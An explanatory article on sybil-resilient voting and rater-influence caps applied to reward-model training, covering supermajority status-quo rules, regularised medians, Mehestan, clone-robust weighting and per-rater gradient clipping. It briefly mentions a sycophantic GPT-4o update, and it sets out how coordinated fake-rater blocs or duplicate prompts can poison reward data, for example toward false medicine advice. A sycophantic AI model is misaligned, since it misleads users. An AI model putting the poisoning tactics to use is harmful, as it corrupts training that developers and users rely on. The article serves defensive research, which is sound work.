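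When there are several proposals, Shahaf and colleagues first set aside those that don't beat the status quo by the safe supermajority. The winner must then beat each remaining rival by the same supermajority, and if none does, the status quo remains. The limit of one third stays the same.

### Dropping the outer votes before taking the median

Some votes set a number, such as how long a chatbot's answers should be. Each voter names an ideal value, and without sybils the community could adopt the median. Shahaf and colleagues see no safe way to choose a number when none is already in place, because a single sybil can shift the median in an unknown direction. They consider changes to an existing number instead.

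If the median of all votes is above the current value, the rule guards against the worst case, in which every sybil voted for an extremely high value. It drops the highest votes, up to the share $b$, and takes the median of the rest. If this second median is still above the current value, it becomes the new value. Otherwise nothing changes. When the first median is below the current value, the rule drops the lowest votes in the same way.

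Suppose eleven people, up to two of whom may be sybils, give these ideal answer lengths in words: 150, 200, 220, 250, 280, 300, 350, 400, 400, 800 and 800. The median is 300. If the current length is 200, the rule drops the two 800s and adopts the median of the other nine, which is 280. If the current length is 290, the rule keeps it, because the majority who want longer answers may include sybils.

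Dropping the top votes puts the new median at the $(1-b)/2$ quantile of all the votes, and dropping the bottom votes puts it at the $(1+b)/2$ quantile. The honest median must lie between these two values if the bloc's share is at most $b$. So the rule keeps the current value if it is inside that range and otherwise moves it to the nearer end. Shahaf and colleagues show that no safe rule can go further, because the dropped votes may all be from sybils, in which case the nearer end is the honest median.

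Liveness again requires $b < 1/3$. If all honest voters vote for a higher value and all sybils vote for a lower one, the sybils cast the lowest fraction $b$ of the votes. The $(1-b)/2$ quantile is then an honest vote only if $b < (1-b)/2$, which simplifies to $b < 1/3$.

Five sybils pulled the median score for the joke about the politician from 7 to 1. With an allowance for 5% sybils, the range runs from 1 to 7, so this rule prevents the drop, but only by keeping the score from before the vote.

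Meir, Talmon and colleagues (2022), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout*, reach the same results by adding virtual votes for the status quo instead of dropping votes, then applying an ordinary voting rule. With $n$ real votes and $bn$ virtual ones, a proposal needs more than half of $(1+b)n$ votes, the same safe threshold as before. In the answer-length example, adding two virtual votes for 200 words makes the median of all thirteen votes 280.

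The virtual votes act as Moulin's phantom reports, so the rule remains strategyproof when the options lie on a line. Adding votes is also easier to extend to other kinds of voting than dropping the outer votes, because yes/no votes and rankings have no obvious outer votes to drop.

### When honest voters abstain

Sybils have every reason to vote, while many honest people don't bother. An earlier paper by the same four researchers, *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (2020), works out how much abstention the mechanism can bear. Let $s$ be the sybils' share of everyone entitled to vote and $a$ the share who are honest but abstain. The theorem is that safety and liveness are possible together if

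$$3s + 2a < 1.$$

If the people who abstain are a random selection of the honest voters, the condition relaxes to

$$3s + a < 1.$$

The conditions for safety and liveness both follow from counting votes. Suppose a developer invites 1,000 accounts to vote on a proposal, of which up to 100 may be sybils, and 200 honest people abstain. In the worst case, all the abstainers oppose the proposal, so it could receive 450 honest votes and 100 sybil votes without majority support among the 900 honest people. A safe rule must therefore require more than 550 of the 800 votes cast, or about 69%. The 700 honest voters can reach this number, so the rule is also live.

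If the abstainers have the same opinions as the other honest people, the 700 honest votes represent all 900. A proposal without majority support gets at most 350 of them, plus 100 from sybils, so the safe threshold falls to 450 votes, or 56%.

| Sybils among all eligible | Most abstention allowed, worst case | Most abstention allowed, random |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.5% | 97% |
| 5% | 42.5% | 85% |
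| 10% | 35% | 70% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |

Random abstention does harm only by raising the sybils' share of the votes cast to $b = s/(1-a)$, so the second condition is equivalent to $b < 1/3$. The limit is much stricter in the worst case. Even with no sybils, fewer than half of the voters can abstain, because a safe rule has to count every absent voter as a vote for the status quo.

The random case needs one virtual vote for each possible sybil, and the worst case needs an additional one for each abstainer. Delegation, also studied in the 2020 paper, lets people who would otherwise abstain pass their vote to a participant. This helps to the extent that the delegates vote as the absent people would have.

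### Proposals in a general metric space

A community may also have to decide on a ranking, a budget or the text of a rule. Shapiro and Talmon (2026), in *Constitutional Governance in Metric Spaces*, extend the protected status quo to any kind of decision that comes with a distance $d$. Each member $i$ submits an ideal outcome $v_i$. If $S$ is the status quo, the member's utility from a proposal $x$ is

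$$u_i(x) = d(v_i, S) - d(v_i, x),$$

which is positive if $x$ is closer to the member's ideal than the status quo is.

The *generalised median* then turns these utilities into one score. With $n$ members and a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half, the score of $x$ is the $\lceil\tau n\rceil$-th largest of its $n$ utilities, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. When $n$ is odd and $\tau = 1/2$, this is the ordinary median utility. The score is a single member's utility, unlike the ordinary metric median, which adds up distances.

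A proposal passes the *supermajority gate* if at least $\lceil\tau n\rceil$ members prefer it to the status quo. Under the generalised median, a proposal passes exactly when its score is positive. The passing proposal with the highest score wins, and if none passes, the status quo stays.

In an example from the paper, five members of a cooperative vote on a commission rate, currently 20%. Their ideal rates are 10%, 15%, 18%, 22% and 25%. The table lists their utilities in the same order, in percentage points.

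| Proposed rate | Members' utilities | Score, $\tau = 1/2$ | Score, $\tau = 2/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10, 0, −6, −10, −10 | −6 | −10 |
| 15% | 5, 5, −1, −5, −5 | −1 | −5 |
| 18% | 2, 2, 2, −2, −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 22% | −2, −2, −2, 2, 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 25% | −5, −5, −5, −1, 5 | −5 | −5 |

The rate changes to 18% with a threshold of one half but stays at 20% with a threshold of two thirds, because four of the five members would then have to prefer the same new rate.

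The rule scores only the proposals that members submit, so it stays fast even for rankings, where finding the Kemeny median is NP-hard. But the best submitted proposal can be worse than the best possible one, and in simulations with five voters in a two-dimensional space, it was worse 99% of the time. Adding blends of two existing proposals made up 41% of the difference on average with five voters, and 96% with 51.

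Shapiro and Talmon prove that each round ends with either a winner or no change, and that majority votes can't cycle, because the rule compares each proposal only with the status quo. They also prove that a voter on a line can't gain by lying about their ideal point, for any threshold of at least one half.

In two dimensions, a voter can gain by misreporting their ideal. Suppose the status quo is (0, 0) and three voters have ideals (2.5, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, −1). With honest votes and a threshold of one half, (1, 2) wins, and the first voter's utility is 0.89. If the first voter instead claims an ideal of (5, −5), (1, 2) appears to have only one supporter and misses the threshold. The first voter can then propose their real ideal, which wins and gives them a utility of 2.69.

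This lie requires knowing the other votes, so the paper's protocol collects sealed votes before anyone makes further proposals. The theorem for this protocol is weaker than strategyproofness. It guarantees only that, for every lie, there is at least one situation in which the voter would have done better by being honest. That rules out a lie that is never worse than honesty, but not one that usually helps the voter. The proof covers only $\tau = 1/2$, while protection against sybils requires a higher threshold, for which the result is a conjecture.

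Shapiro and Talmon cite the work on sybils as related research but don't prove a sybil bound, although part of one follows from the gate. If $\tau = (1+b)/2$, any winner has the support of at least half of the honest voters, by the same count as for a yes/no vote. On a line, the generalised median with this threshold also picks the same value as the rule that drops the outer votes, apart from the treatment of exact ties.

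When proposals don't lie on a line, the gate doesn't stop sybils from choosing among those that honest voters like. Suppose eight honest voters all prefer both X and Y to the status quo. X gives five of them a utility of 3 and the other three a utility of 1, while Y gives four of them 2 and the other four 1. With a threshold of 60%, each proposal's score is its fifth largest utility, so X wins by 3 to 1. Two sybils then join, reporting utilities of −3 for X and 3 for Y. The score is now the sixth largest utility, and Y wins by 2 to 1. Every honest voter still prefers Y to the status quo, but the sybils have changed which proposal wins.

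### A status quo for reward models

None of these papers discusses reward models, so applying their theorems to reward-model data is an extrapolation. That extrapolation depends first on what would serve as the status quo.

For a single comparison, the obvious candidate is a tie. The three possible labels then lie on a line, with the tie between "A is better" and "B is better", and the developer records a preference only if a safe supermajority of raters shares it. If the developer allows for a bloc of 20%, the threshold is 60%, so with five raters at least four must agree. When 70% of honest raters prefer A and there is no bloc, the chance that four or five choose A is

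$$5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.528.$$

The chance that four or five choose B is 0.031. The other 44% of comparisons stay at the default, even though nobody cheated.

| Label, when 70% of honest raters prefer A | No bloc | Bloc of 20% votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 53% | 27% |
| Tie | 44% | 61% |
| B | 3% | 12% |

With this bloc, a simple majority of five would record B on 39% of comparisons. The higher threshold prevents more than two thirds of those false labels, but it also cuts correct labels from 61% to 27% of comparisons.

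Most of the remaining 12% is not a failure of safety. With five raters, requiring four votes is safe as long as at most two are sybils, and about three quarters of the B labels come from such panels. On those panels, most of the honest raters happened to prefer B. The theorem's guarantee covers the honest raters who vote on the comparison, and a group of only three to five can easily differ from honest raters in general.

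If a vote ends in a tie, the developer can drop the comparison from the training data or keep it as an even split. A dropped comparison has no effect on the reward model's existing preference between the two responses, while an even split trains the model to score them equally.

The second candidate is the current reward model. Its ranking of A and B would stand unless four of the five raters voted against it. If it correctly ranks A first, the ranking survives in 97% of cases without a bloc and in 88% with one. But if it wrongly ranks B first, the raters correct it in only 53% of cases without a bloc and in 27% with one. So the rule protects the model's ranking whether it is right or wrong, even if an earlier bloc has biased the model. A developer training a first reward model has no current model to use as the status quo. A reward model also scores responses on subjects its training data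 barely covers, where its ranking may be little better than a guess.

A third possible status quo is the reference policy, the language model before reinforcement learning. Ordinary RLHF already favours it by penalising drift from it. In the standard form of the penalty, a reward gap of $d$ between two responses multiplies the odds of the first against the second by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This discourages change but sets no threshold for it. A small bloc that shifts the gap slightly also shifts the model's behaviour slightly, while under a supermajority rule it would usually have no effect.

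### Distances and abstainers

A developer who fits a separate reward function to each rater could apply the generalised median to whole functions. A new reward model would replace the current one if enough raters' functions were closer to the new one. The result depends heavily on how distance is measured. Suppose distance is the average error, and the current model's scores are off by 1 point on average from what honest raters want. A new model is off by 0.5 points, except on the 0.3% of prompts about one medicine, where it is off by 10. Its average error is 0.53 points, so every honest rater counts as a supporter. The rule accepts the new model, along with the false advice about the medicine.

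Safety allows this because it only requires that honest voters prefer the whole package to the status quo. If the distance were the largest error on any prompt, the new model would fail, but so might most useful updates, since almost any update makes some answer worse. For votes on the text of rules, Shapiro and Talmon say that communities need a distance that measures differences in meaning rather than wording.

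Voting separately on each subject would expose the change to the medicine, but it would also increase the number of abstainers. In reward modelling, anyone who could have judged a comparison but didn't is an abstainer. If five of 1,000 raters judge a comparison, $a$ is about 0.995 and the worst-case condition fails even without sybils. Assigning raters at random makes the milder condition more appropriate and also keeps most sybils from voting on any given comparison. But the milder condition assumes that the honest people who vote represent the honest people who don't, and five raters can't reliably do that.

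Most honest product users don't vote, but sybils choose to. If one user in 1,000 gives feedback on a subject and all the sybils do, sybils must make up less than 0.034% of all users for the guarantee to hold. This limit also assumes that the honest users who respond are typical. Meta's figure of one "love" reaction per 1,000 messages suggests that such low participation is realistic. Angry or delighted people probably click more often, so the worst case, in which no guarantee is possible, may be closer to the truth.

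### Many safe decisions can add up to a biased model

The theorems treat each vote as a decision with its own result. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* also covers votes on many yes/no issues at once, but the issues in a reward model are not separate, because the model generalises from one comparison to others. A bloc can selectively block changes so that those that pass all shift the model in the same direction.

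Suppose each comparison has a longer and a shorter response. Honest raters split 70% to 30% on every comparison, favouring the longer response on half of them and the shorter one on the other half. A bloc making up 20% of raters always votes for the longer response. With very large panels and a threshold of 60%, the shorter response gets only 56% of the votes when honest raters prefer it, so the comparison stays at the default. When honest raters prefer the longer response, it gets 76% and wins. The recorded labels therefore all agree with the honest majority, but they also all favour the longer response.

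With five raters, the effect is weaker but still worse than under the ordinary methods. The last column shows the general preference for length that a Bradley-Terry model would learn if length were the only feature it could use. Without a bloc, this preference would be zero in every row.

| Training data | Share favouring the longer response | Learned gap in favour of length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw votes | 60% | 0.41 |
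| Majority of five | 65% | 0.61 |
| Four of five, other comparisons dropped | 73% | 1.00 |
| Four of five, other comparisons kept as ties | 62% | 0.50 |

The rule that is safest for each comparison produces the most biased model if the developer drops the undecided comparisons. Keeping them as ties halves the bias, but raw votes still produce less. Using the current reward model as the default wouldn't solve the problem, because over successive rounds the rule would allow changes towards longer answers and block most changes towards shorter ones.

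The higher threshold would also discard a lot of data in ordinary use. People can revise a proposal after a referendum fails, but a dataset of 100,000 comparisons with the same 70–30 split would lose about 44,000 of them. The remaining comparisons would mostly be easy ones, since those with strong agreement among honest raters pass more often.

### A few decisions with many voters

These voting rules most plausibly transfer to model training when a developer asks people to vote on a few explicit rules or principles, such as whether a chatbot should give the usual dose of a medicine or tell the user to ask a pharmacist. The developer's current rule is a natural status quo, and keeping it for another few months is usually tolerable.

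A large vote also makes the threshold much less likely to block a change that most honest voters want. If 70% of honest voters want a change and there is no bloc, the change has a 98% chance of passing a 60% threshold when 100 people vote, compared with 53% when five vote. The developer can check a sample of the accounts and invite voters at random, which limits both sybils and self-selection. If 1,000 accounts are invited and 800 vote, as in the earlier example, the rule requires more than 450 votes if abstention is random, and more than 550 if the developer assumes the worst.

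These rules still limit liveness, the ability to change the status quo. If a rule is set to withstand 20% sybils and a bloc of that size votes no, 75% of honest voters must support a change for it to pass, regardless of how many people vote. A developer with good evidence that sybils are below 5% needs only 55%. Better identity checks therefore help more than a larger electorate.

Safety wouldn't help against a change that honest people like and later regret. OpenAI could have put its sycophantic update to GPT-4o to such a vote, with the previous model as the status quo, but the users in the small trial seemed to like the update, so it might well have passed.

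The developer also has to get an adopted rule into the reward model, perhaps through the instructions that raters follow when they compare responses. A bloc that lost the vote can ignore those instructions and label as it pleases, since each comparison has only one or a few raters. But the developer can check those labels against the written rule. If the rule is to refer users to a pharmacist, a reviewer can see that a rater keeps choosing answers that state a dose, without knowing what most raters would have preferred.

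## Capping the influence of each account

A supermajority threshold, like a median, protects a result only while the bloc's share of the votes stays below some limit. The bloc can exceed that limit when a comparison has only one rater or a subject attracts more sybils than honest raters. Another kind of guarantee caps how much each account can change a score, no matter who else has voted.

### A limit on what one voter can change

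In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah and colleagues call this guarantee *Lipschitz resilience*. Voters give scores to items, and each voter leaves most items blank. A voting rule $V$ is $L$-Lipschitz resilient if removing all of one voter's scores never changes the result for any item by more than $L$:

$$|V_a(\theta) - V_a(\theta_{-n})| \le L \quad \text{for every item } a, \text{ voter } n \text{ and set of scores } \theta.$$

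Removing one malicious voter changes a score by at most $L$, so $F$ malicious voters can together move it by at most $F \cdot L$, even if no honest person has scored the item.

When scores can be any number, neither the mean nor the median has this property for any $L$. One voter can move the mean to any value. For the median, suppose that half of the voters score an item 0 and the other half score it $2L$. Any value in between is a median, and Allouah and colleagues take the one closest to zero, which is 0. One more voter who reports $2L$ moves the median to $2L$, however many voters there already are. On a bounded scale, every rule satisfies the definition if $L$ is the width of the scale, so the guarantee is useful only when $L$ is much smaller than that.

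### The regularised median

The ordinary median is the point $z$ with the smallest total distance to the reported scores. The *quadratically regularised median* adds a penalty for moving away from a default value, which we can take to be zero:

$$\text{QrMed}_L(\theta) = \arg\min_z \left\{ \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n| \right\}.$$

Each voter pulls the result towards their own score with a force of one unit, however far away it is. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls the result back to zero with a force of $z/L$. When the result doesn't coincide with anyone's score, the forces balance at

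$$z = L \times (\text{scores above } z - \text{scores below } z).$$

Suppose that $F$ sybils are the only voters on an item, and all report a very high score. The result stops at $FL$. If $h$ honest voters have also scored the item zero, each of their votes offsets one sybil's, so the result stays at zero until $F$ exceeds $h$ and then rises to at most $(F-h)L$.

The proof of resilience uses the same balance. Adding or removing a voter changes the total force by at most one unit, and the spring offsets this change by stretching or shrinking by at most $L$.

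The table compares three rules on a scale from 1 to 7, with a default of 4 and $L = 0.1$. The second row is the joke about the politician.

| Honest scores | Sybil scores | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Five 7s | none → 7 | none → 7 | 4 → 4.5 |
| 52 sevens, 48 ones | Five 1s | 4.1 → 4.0 | 7 → 1 | 4.4 → 3.9 |
| 60 sixes | 50 ones | 6 → 3.7 | 6 → 6 | 6 → 5 |
| 10 sixes | Five 1s | 6 → 4.3 | 6 → 6 | 5 → 4.5 |

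The regularised median does best on the item that only sybils have scored, and it removes the ordinary median's jump when honest raters are split. But where honest raters agree and outnumber the bloc, the ordinary median doesn't move, while the regularised one does. The last row shows a drawback that exists even without sybils. Ten honest raters all think the item deserves a 6, but ten voters can move the result only one point from the default. With few voters, the result depends on how many people voted as well as on what they thought.

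For a single item, the regularised median is one of the strategyproof rules that Moulin described. With $n$ voters, it equals the ordinary median of their scores and $n+1$ phantom scores, placed at $-nL, -(n-2)L, \dots, nL$. A voter who wants the result close to their own ideal therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. This guarantee does not cover opening a second account, which adds a real score and also pushes the outermost phantoms further out.

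### Mehestan

Voters use scales differently, and a voter who scores only good items may call the worst of them a 1. Allouah and colleagues proved that no reasonable method can correct for this by rescaling each voter's scores in isolation. Their algorithm, Mehestan, named after an early Asian proto-parliament, compares voters with each other. It has four steps:

1. It stretches each voter's scores so that their lowest is 0 and their highest is 1.
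2. It looks for pairs of items that two voters have both scored, and calculates how much wider one voter's gap between the items is than the other's. Combining these ratios gives each voter a scaling factor.
3. It compares the rescaled scores on shared items to find out how far each voter's scores sit above or below other people's, and shifts them accordingly.
4. It takes the regularised median of the adjusted scores on each item.

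In the paper's example, four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of the voters score only the first three, as −3, −2 and 0. The others score only the last three, as 0, 4 and 6. After the first step, the two groups' scores are 0, 1/3, 1 and 0, 2/3, 1. The second and third items, which both groups scored, are now 2/3 apart in each group, so neither group needs rescaling. But the first group's scores for these items are 1/3 higher than the second group's, so Mehestan lowers all the first group's scores by 1/6 and raises all the second group's by 1/6. The four items then get −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, which have the same relative spacing as the true scores.

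A malicious voter could attack the second and third steps by distorting other people's scales, so these steps also cap each voter's influence, using a *Lipschitz-robustified mean*. It takes a regularised median with a cap of $L/4$ as its centre and sets a cut-off $LN/4$ away on either side, where $N$ is the number of inputs. It moves any input beyond a cut-off to that cut-off, then averages all $N$ inputs. One voter can shift the centre by $L/4$, the cut-off distance by another $L/4$ and the average by $L/2$, which adds up to $L$. The cut-offs widen as more people vote, so if all inputs lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, the result is the plain mean once $N$ reaches $8\Delta/L$. Mehestan uses $L/7$ in place of $L$ at each step, so that one voter's effects on all the steps together stay within $L$.

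Allouah and colleagues proved that Mehestan recovers the true scores, up to a change of scale, if all voters agree on them, every two voters have scored a suitable pair of items in common, and each item has more than

$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest non-zero gap}}\right)^2$$

voters. In the four-item example, the largest gap is 4 and the smallest is 1, so $N_0$ is $128/L$, or 1,280 voters per item when $L = 0.1$. Making each account half as powerful doubles the number of honest voters required. The condition of unanimity is also strict. The researchers conjecture that no rule with capped influence can recover the preferences of a mere majority in the same way.

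The researchers tested the algorithm on 150 simulated voters and 300 items. The honest voters agreed on the items' true scores but used different scales. To make the missing scores uneven, the researchers deleted the scores that half of the voters gave the best fifth of items and the scores that the other half gave the worst fifth. They then measured how closely each method's results correlated with the true scores.

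Without malicious voters, Mehestan recovered the true scores when voters had scored enough of the items. Taking medians of the raw scores failed. Taking medians after rescaling each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 also failed, although it did better than Mehestan when voters had scored very few items. Setting $L$ to 0.1 gave only slightly worse results than no cap. The theorem is therefore very pessimistic here. With 300 random items, some pair will have nearly equal scores, so $N_0$ is typically over a trillion.

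In the test with malicious voters, each honest voter scored about 8% of the items, while each malicious voter scored all 300, so malicious voters cast most of the votes on a typical item once they made up more than about 7% of accounts. Mehestan with $L = 0.1$ tolerated them better than the version without a cap, which did poorly because malicious voters could distort everyone's scales. But the malicious voters all submitted the same random scores, so the simulation doesn't show how Mehestan would handle a bloc that knew the algorithm and was trying to promote something.

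### What an extra account buys

The limit, $F \cdot L$, grows with the number of accounts. To move an item one point from the default when $L = 0.1$, a bloc needs ten accounts if nobody else has scored the item, and 40 if 30 honest voters have scored it at the default. If accounts cost 100 dollars each, the sum that one dealer took from AlgorithmWatch's reporters, these attacks cost 1,000 and 4,000 dollars. If accounts are free, the attacks take only effort. Allouah and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years, which suggests that accounts can be cheap on an open platform.

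A developer might hope to find a weighting that makes extra accounts useless. Say that an account with $x$ comparisons gets a weight of $w(x)$. Splitting one account into two changes nothing only if

$$w(x+y) = w(x) + w(y),$$

and the only continuous weights that satisfy this are proportional to $x$. So the weighting that ignores splitting is the one with no cap, under which the busiest people have the most influence. Any cap rewards splitting. If an account's weight is the square root of its number of comparisons, a person with 100 comparisons has a weight of 10 on one account and 100 on a hundred accounts.

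*Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for measures of economic inequality. If people can't alter a measure by dividing their wealth among false names, it can depend only on the total wealth, so it can't measure inequality. The same tension appears in *DAWO voting* (2026), a set of slides on the computer scientist Bryan Ford's website. The slides describe basing influence on wealth as a largely solved problem and basing it on persons as a largely unsolved one. To give people equal influence, a developer needs evidence from outside the votes about which accounts belong to different people.

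### Trust networks and identity checks

Mehestan can use such evidence to set each account's voting rights. An account $n$ with voting rights $w_n$ pulls on a score with a force of $w_n$ instead of 1. Allouah and colleagues proved that a bloc can then move a score by at most $L$ times its total voting rights, so a thousand accounts with voting rights of 0.001 each have no more influence together than one account with voting rights of 1.

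Tournesol is a platform where volunteers compare online videos to recommend the most valuable ones. Its software pipeline, Solidago, assigns trust to accounts before it processes any votes. An account starts with some trust if it has a verified email address from a domain where fake identities are hard to create, such as a university's. Trusted accounts can then pass trust to others by vouching for them. Solidago converts trust into voting rights, fits a generalised Bradley-Terry model to each contributor's comparisons, puts the resulting scores on a common scale and combines them with a rule similar to the regularised median.

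An email domain is only as reliable as the organisation that runs it, because someone who can create addresses at a trusted university could open many trusted accounts. Honest people without such an address also have to find someone to vouch for them. Tournesol's contributors may accept this, but a company that wants feedback from all its users would lose many of them.

Vouching can limit the influence of sybils if each person has a limited amount of trust to pass on. If a bloc persuades ten honest people to vouch for some of its accounts, and each vouch can carry at most one vote, then at most ten votes can flow into the bloc's part of the network. This holds whether the bloc has 20 accounts or 20,000, and however much they vouch for each other. The limit is known as the *maximum flow*. Allouah and colleagues point out that a 2009 voting system used maximum flow to limit fake votes, but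 that it is unclear how to judge the quality of the votes that remain.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it costs to get around such a network. It builds ratings for online service providers from 66 million payments by AI agents, worth 6.1 million dollars. A provider's rating for a given buyer depends on chains of payments that connect it to providers the buyer already uses. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard rating based on similar buyers. That is a strong deterrent only if buyers spend a lot, and the payments in this dataset averaged nine cents. The ratings also differ from buyer to buyer, so a sybil that nobody in a buyer's network has paid has little effect on that buyer. A reward model normally gives one score that applies to everyone.

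*Proof of personhood* aims to certify that each account belongs to a different person, without necessarily revealing who. The slides in *DAWO voting* say it should be open to all real people, give them equal power, work verifiably correctly, and protect privacy. These goals conflict in practice. A stricter check of documents or faces may stop more sybils, but it collects more private data and excludes more people who lack the right papers.

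Even a perfect check would establish only that each account is registered to a different person. That person may not be the one who does the rating, since account dealers use borrowed papers. A developer would have to repeat the check while people work, which costs more and is more intrusive.

Reliable failure rates for any of these methods are hard to obtain. Yaish and colleagues note that methods for identifying sybils on blockchains are difficult to validate because nobody knows which accounts belong together. A developer can plant test accounts and count how many get through, but real account dealers may have better tricks than the developer's. Choosing raters by their background isn't a substitute. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how consistently people judged harm.

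### Duplicate responses and duplicate raters

Sybils are duplicate voters, but the items people vote on can also be duplicated. Most recent work on reward models concerns duplicate responses.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that near-copies of a response can change a reward model even if every rater is honest. When all pairs have equally many comparisons, ordinary reward modelling ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 65% and B's is 60%, so A comes first. Adding a near-copy of C changes the ranking even if no rater's preferences change, because A's average falls to 63% and B's rises to 70%, which puts B first.

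Their remedy gives less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in a space of features and weight it by the share of the space closer to it than to any other response. A response and its near-copy then roughly split the weight that the original would have had alone, so the rewards of the other responses hardly change. In a small experiment, the researchers asked a language model to describe Paris and also prompted it to simulate raters who cared about food, art or romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but all three topics kept roughly the same scores under the weighted method.

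The split between copies can be very uneven. In one example, three responses sit at corners of a square, and the one at the top right has weight 0.375. After a near-copy appears slightly to its left, the copy gets 0.395 and the original gets 0.025. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise the method because an attacker could take nearly all of a response's weight by placing a copy next to it.

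A newer method avoids this problem and works with any distance. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, designed it for news feeds in which an influence campaign posts thousands of variations on one message. The simplest version links all posts that lie within a distance $r$ of each other. Posts with exactly the same links form a class, and every class gets equal weight, which its posts share equally. The final weights average the results for all values of $r$ up to a limit $\alpha$. If a feed has three unrelated posts and someone copies one of them 97 times, the copies and their original get 98% of the weight when all posts count equally, but only a third under this method.

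For copies that aren't exact, Berriaud and colleagues proved that the campaign's total weight is at most what the posts near its message had before, plus

$$\frac{2\,|S|^2\rho}{\alpha},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of original posts, $\rho$ is the greatest distance between the message and a variation, and the average counts all values of $r$ equally. The number of variations doesn't appear in this bound. But with 100 original posts the extra term is $20{,}000\,\rho/\alpha$, so the bound says nothing unless the variations are at least 20,000 times closer to the message than the limit $\alpha$. Paraphrases may well be further apart than that. The method might still work on them, but the theorem doesn't show it.

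These weights would help a developer whose users write their own prompts. A bloc that floods the data with near-identical questions about one medicine would increase that subject's total weight much less than it does now. But the weights don't change the bloc's share within the subject. If 700 honest reports and 300 from a bloc all concern the same question, all 1,000 share the reduced weight, and the bloc still has 30% of it.

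Applying the same idea to raters is dangerous. Suppose that 100 honest raters prefer A and one sybil prefers B. Judged by their votes, the honest raters are exact copies of each other, so they form one class, the sybil forms another, and each class gets half of the weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer proposed their weights for the tasks in a benchmark, where, they point out, votes don't have to be treated equally as they do in ordinary voting. Agreement among people is often a sign that they are right, and telling honest agreement from coordination takes more evidence than one vote from each rater.

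### Capping a rater's effect on a reward model

In principle, a developer could apply the regularised median to each comparison. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as −1, the result is $L$ times the sum of the votes, limited to the range from −1 to 1. With $L = 0.2$, a single vote gives a weak preference of 0.2, and a full preference of 1 requires five unanimous raters.

This achieves little when every comparison has one rater. Every label shrinks from 1 to 0.2, so the bloc's share stays the same. The reward model still combines many weak labels into a strong preference. An account that has labelled a thousand comparisons also still has a thousand times the influence of an account that has labelled one, so the developer has to cap each account's influence on the trained model.

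The simplest way is to limit the number of comparisons per account. For a linear reward model, this gives a guarantee of the same kind as the regularised median's. Suppose that the developer chooses the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \sum_i \ell_i(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the total loss on account $i$'s comparisons and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. If the features of two compared responses never differ by more than a length of 1, each comparison pulls on the weights with a force of at most 1, and an account with at most $m$ comparisons pulls with at most $m$. The penalty pushes back like a spring, so removing the account moves the weights by at most $m/\lambda$. No reward gap between two such responses can change by more than that.

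With $m = 50$ and $\lambda = 500$, one account can change a gap by at most 0.1 and ten accounts by at most 1. The penalty again limits what the model learns about subjects with little honest data. If 70% of honest raters prefer one side of an issue that affects a single feature, the model should learn a gap of 0.85. With this penalty, it needs about 2,200 honest comparisons on the issue to learn half of that. The argument doesn't apply to a neural network, because its training has no single best solution for the penalty to hold in place.

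A limit on comparisons per account also helps less if accounts can choose which comparisons they label. The attack by Wu and colleagues that promoted the worst response needed about 90 flipped labels. Nine accounts limited to ten comparisons each could supply them.

For neural networks, developers can instead cap each rater's influence at every step of training. The usual method adds up or averages the gradients from a rater's comparisons, then shrinks the result to a set length $C$ if it is longer. Even a rater with 10,000 comparisons then contributes a gradient no longer than $C$. For WebGPT, where five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, a tight cap would have cut those five contractors' share of the total influence to roughly 9%.

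Averaging each rater's gradients gives more weight per comparison to accounts that judge fewer comparisons. Suppose that 1,000 honest raters judge 100 comparisons each, including one about a certain medicine, and ten sybils each judge a single comparison about that medicine. The sybils supply about 1% of the reports on the medicine. But after averaging, the medicine accounts for a hundredth of each honest rater's weight and all of each sybil's, so the ten sybils have as much influence on it as all 1,000 honest raters. That is enough to reverse a preference that 70% of honest raters share. Adding up the gradients and shrinking only the long ones avoids this problem, because an account with one comparison then contributes at most that comparison's gradient.

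Researchers have already trained reward models with caps of this kind, but to protect privacy. *Differential privacy* is a guarantee that the result of a computation would have been almost as likely without a particular piece of data. At the level of raters, it requires that changing all of one rater's labels multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny extra probability $\delta$. The usual method is to cap each rater's influence and add enough random noise to hide it. Allouah and colleagues note that Mehestan also becomes differentially private if one adds noise in proportion to $L$.

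Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, compared several such methods, including plain per-rater clipping. Their method, AUP-RLHF, replaces clipping with a filter. It averages each rater's gradients and drops a rater if fewer than half of the others in the batch have an average close to theirs. Because the remaining averages are similar, the method can add less noise. They tested it on film reviews (2,500 users with ten comparisons each) and on summaries of Reddit posts (1,800 users with 50 comparisons each).

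At the stricter privacy setting, $\varepsilon = 3$, training with AUP-RLHF made the model worse. The trained model's summaries beat those from the model before preference training only 39% of the time. At $\varepsilon = 8$, they won 63% of the time. AUP-RLHF did better than clipping, whose noise was about four times as large at $\varepsilon = 8$.

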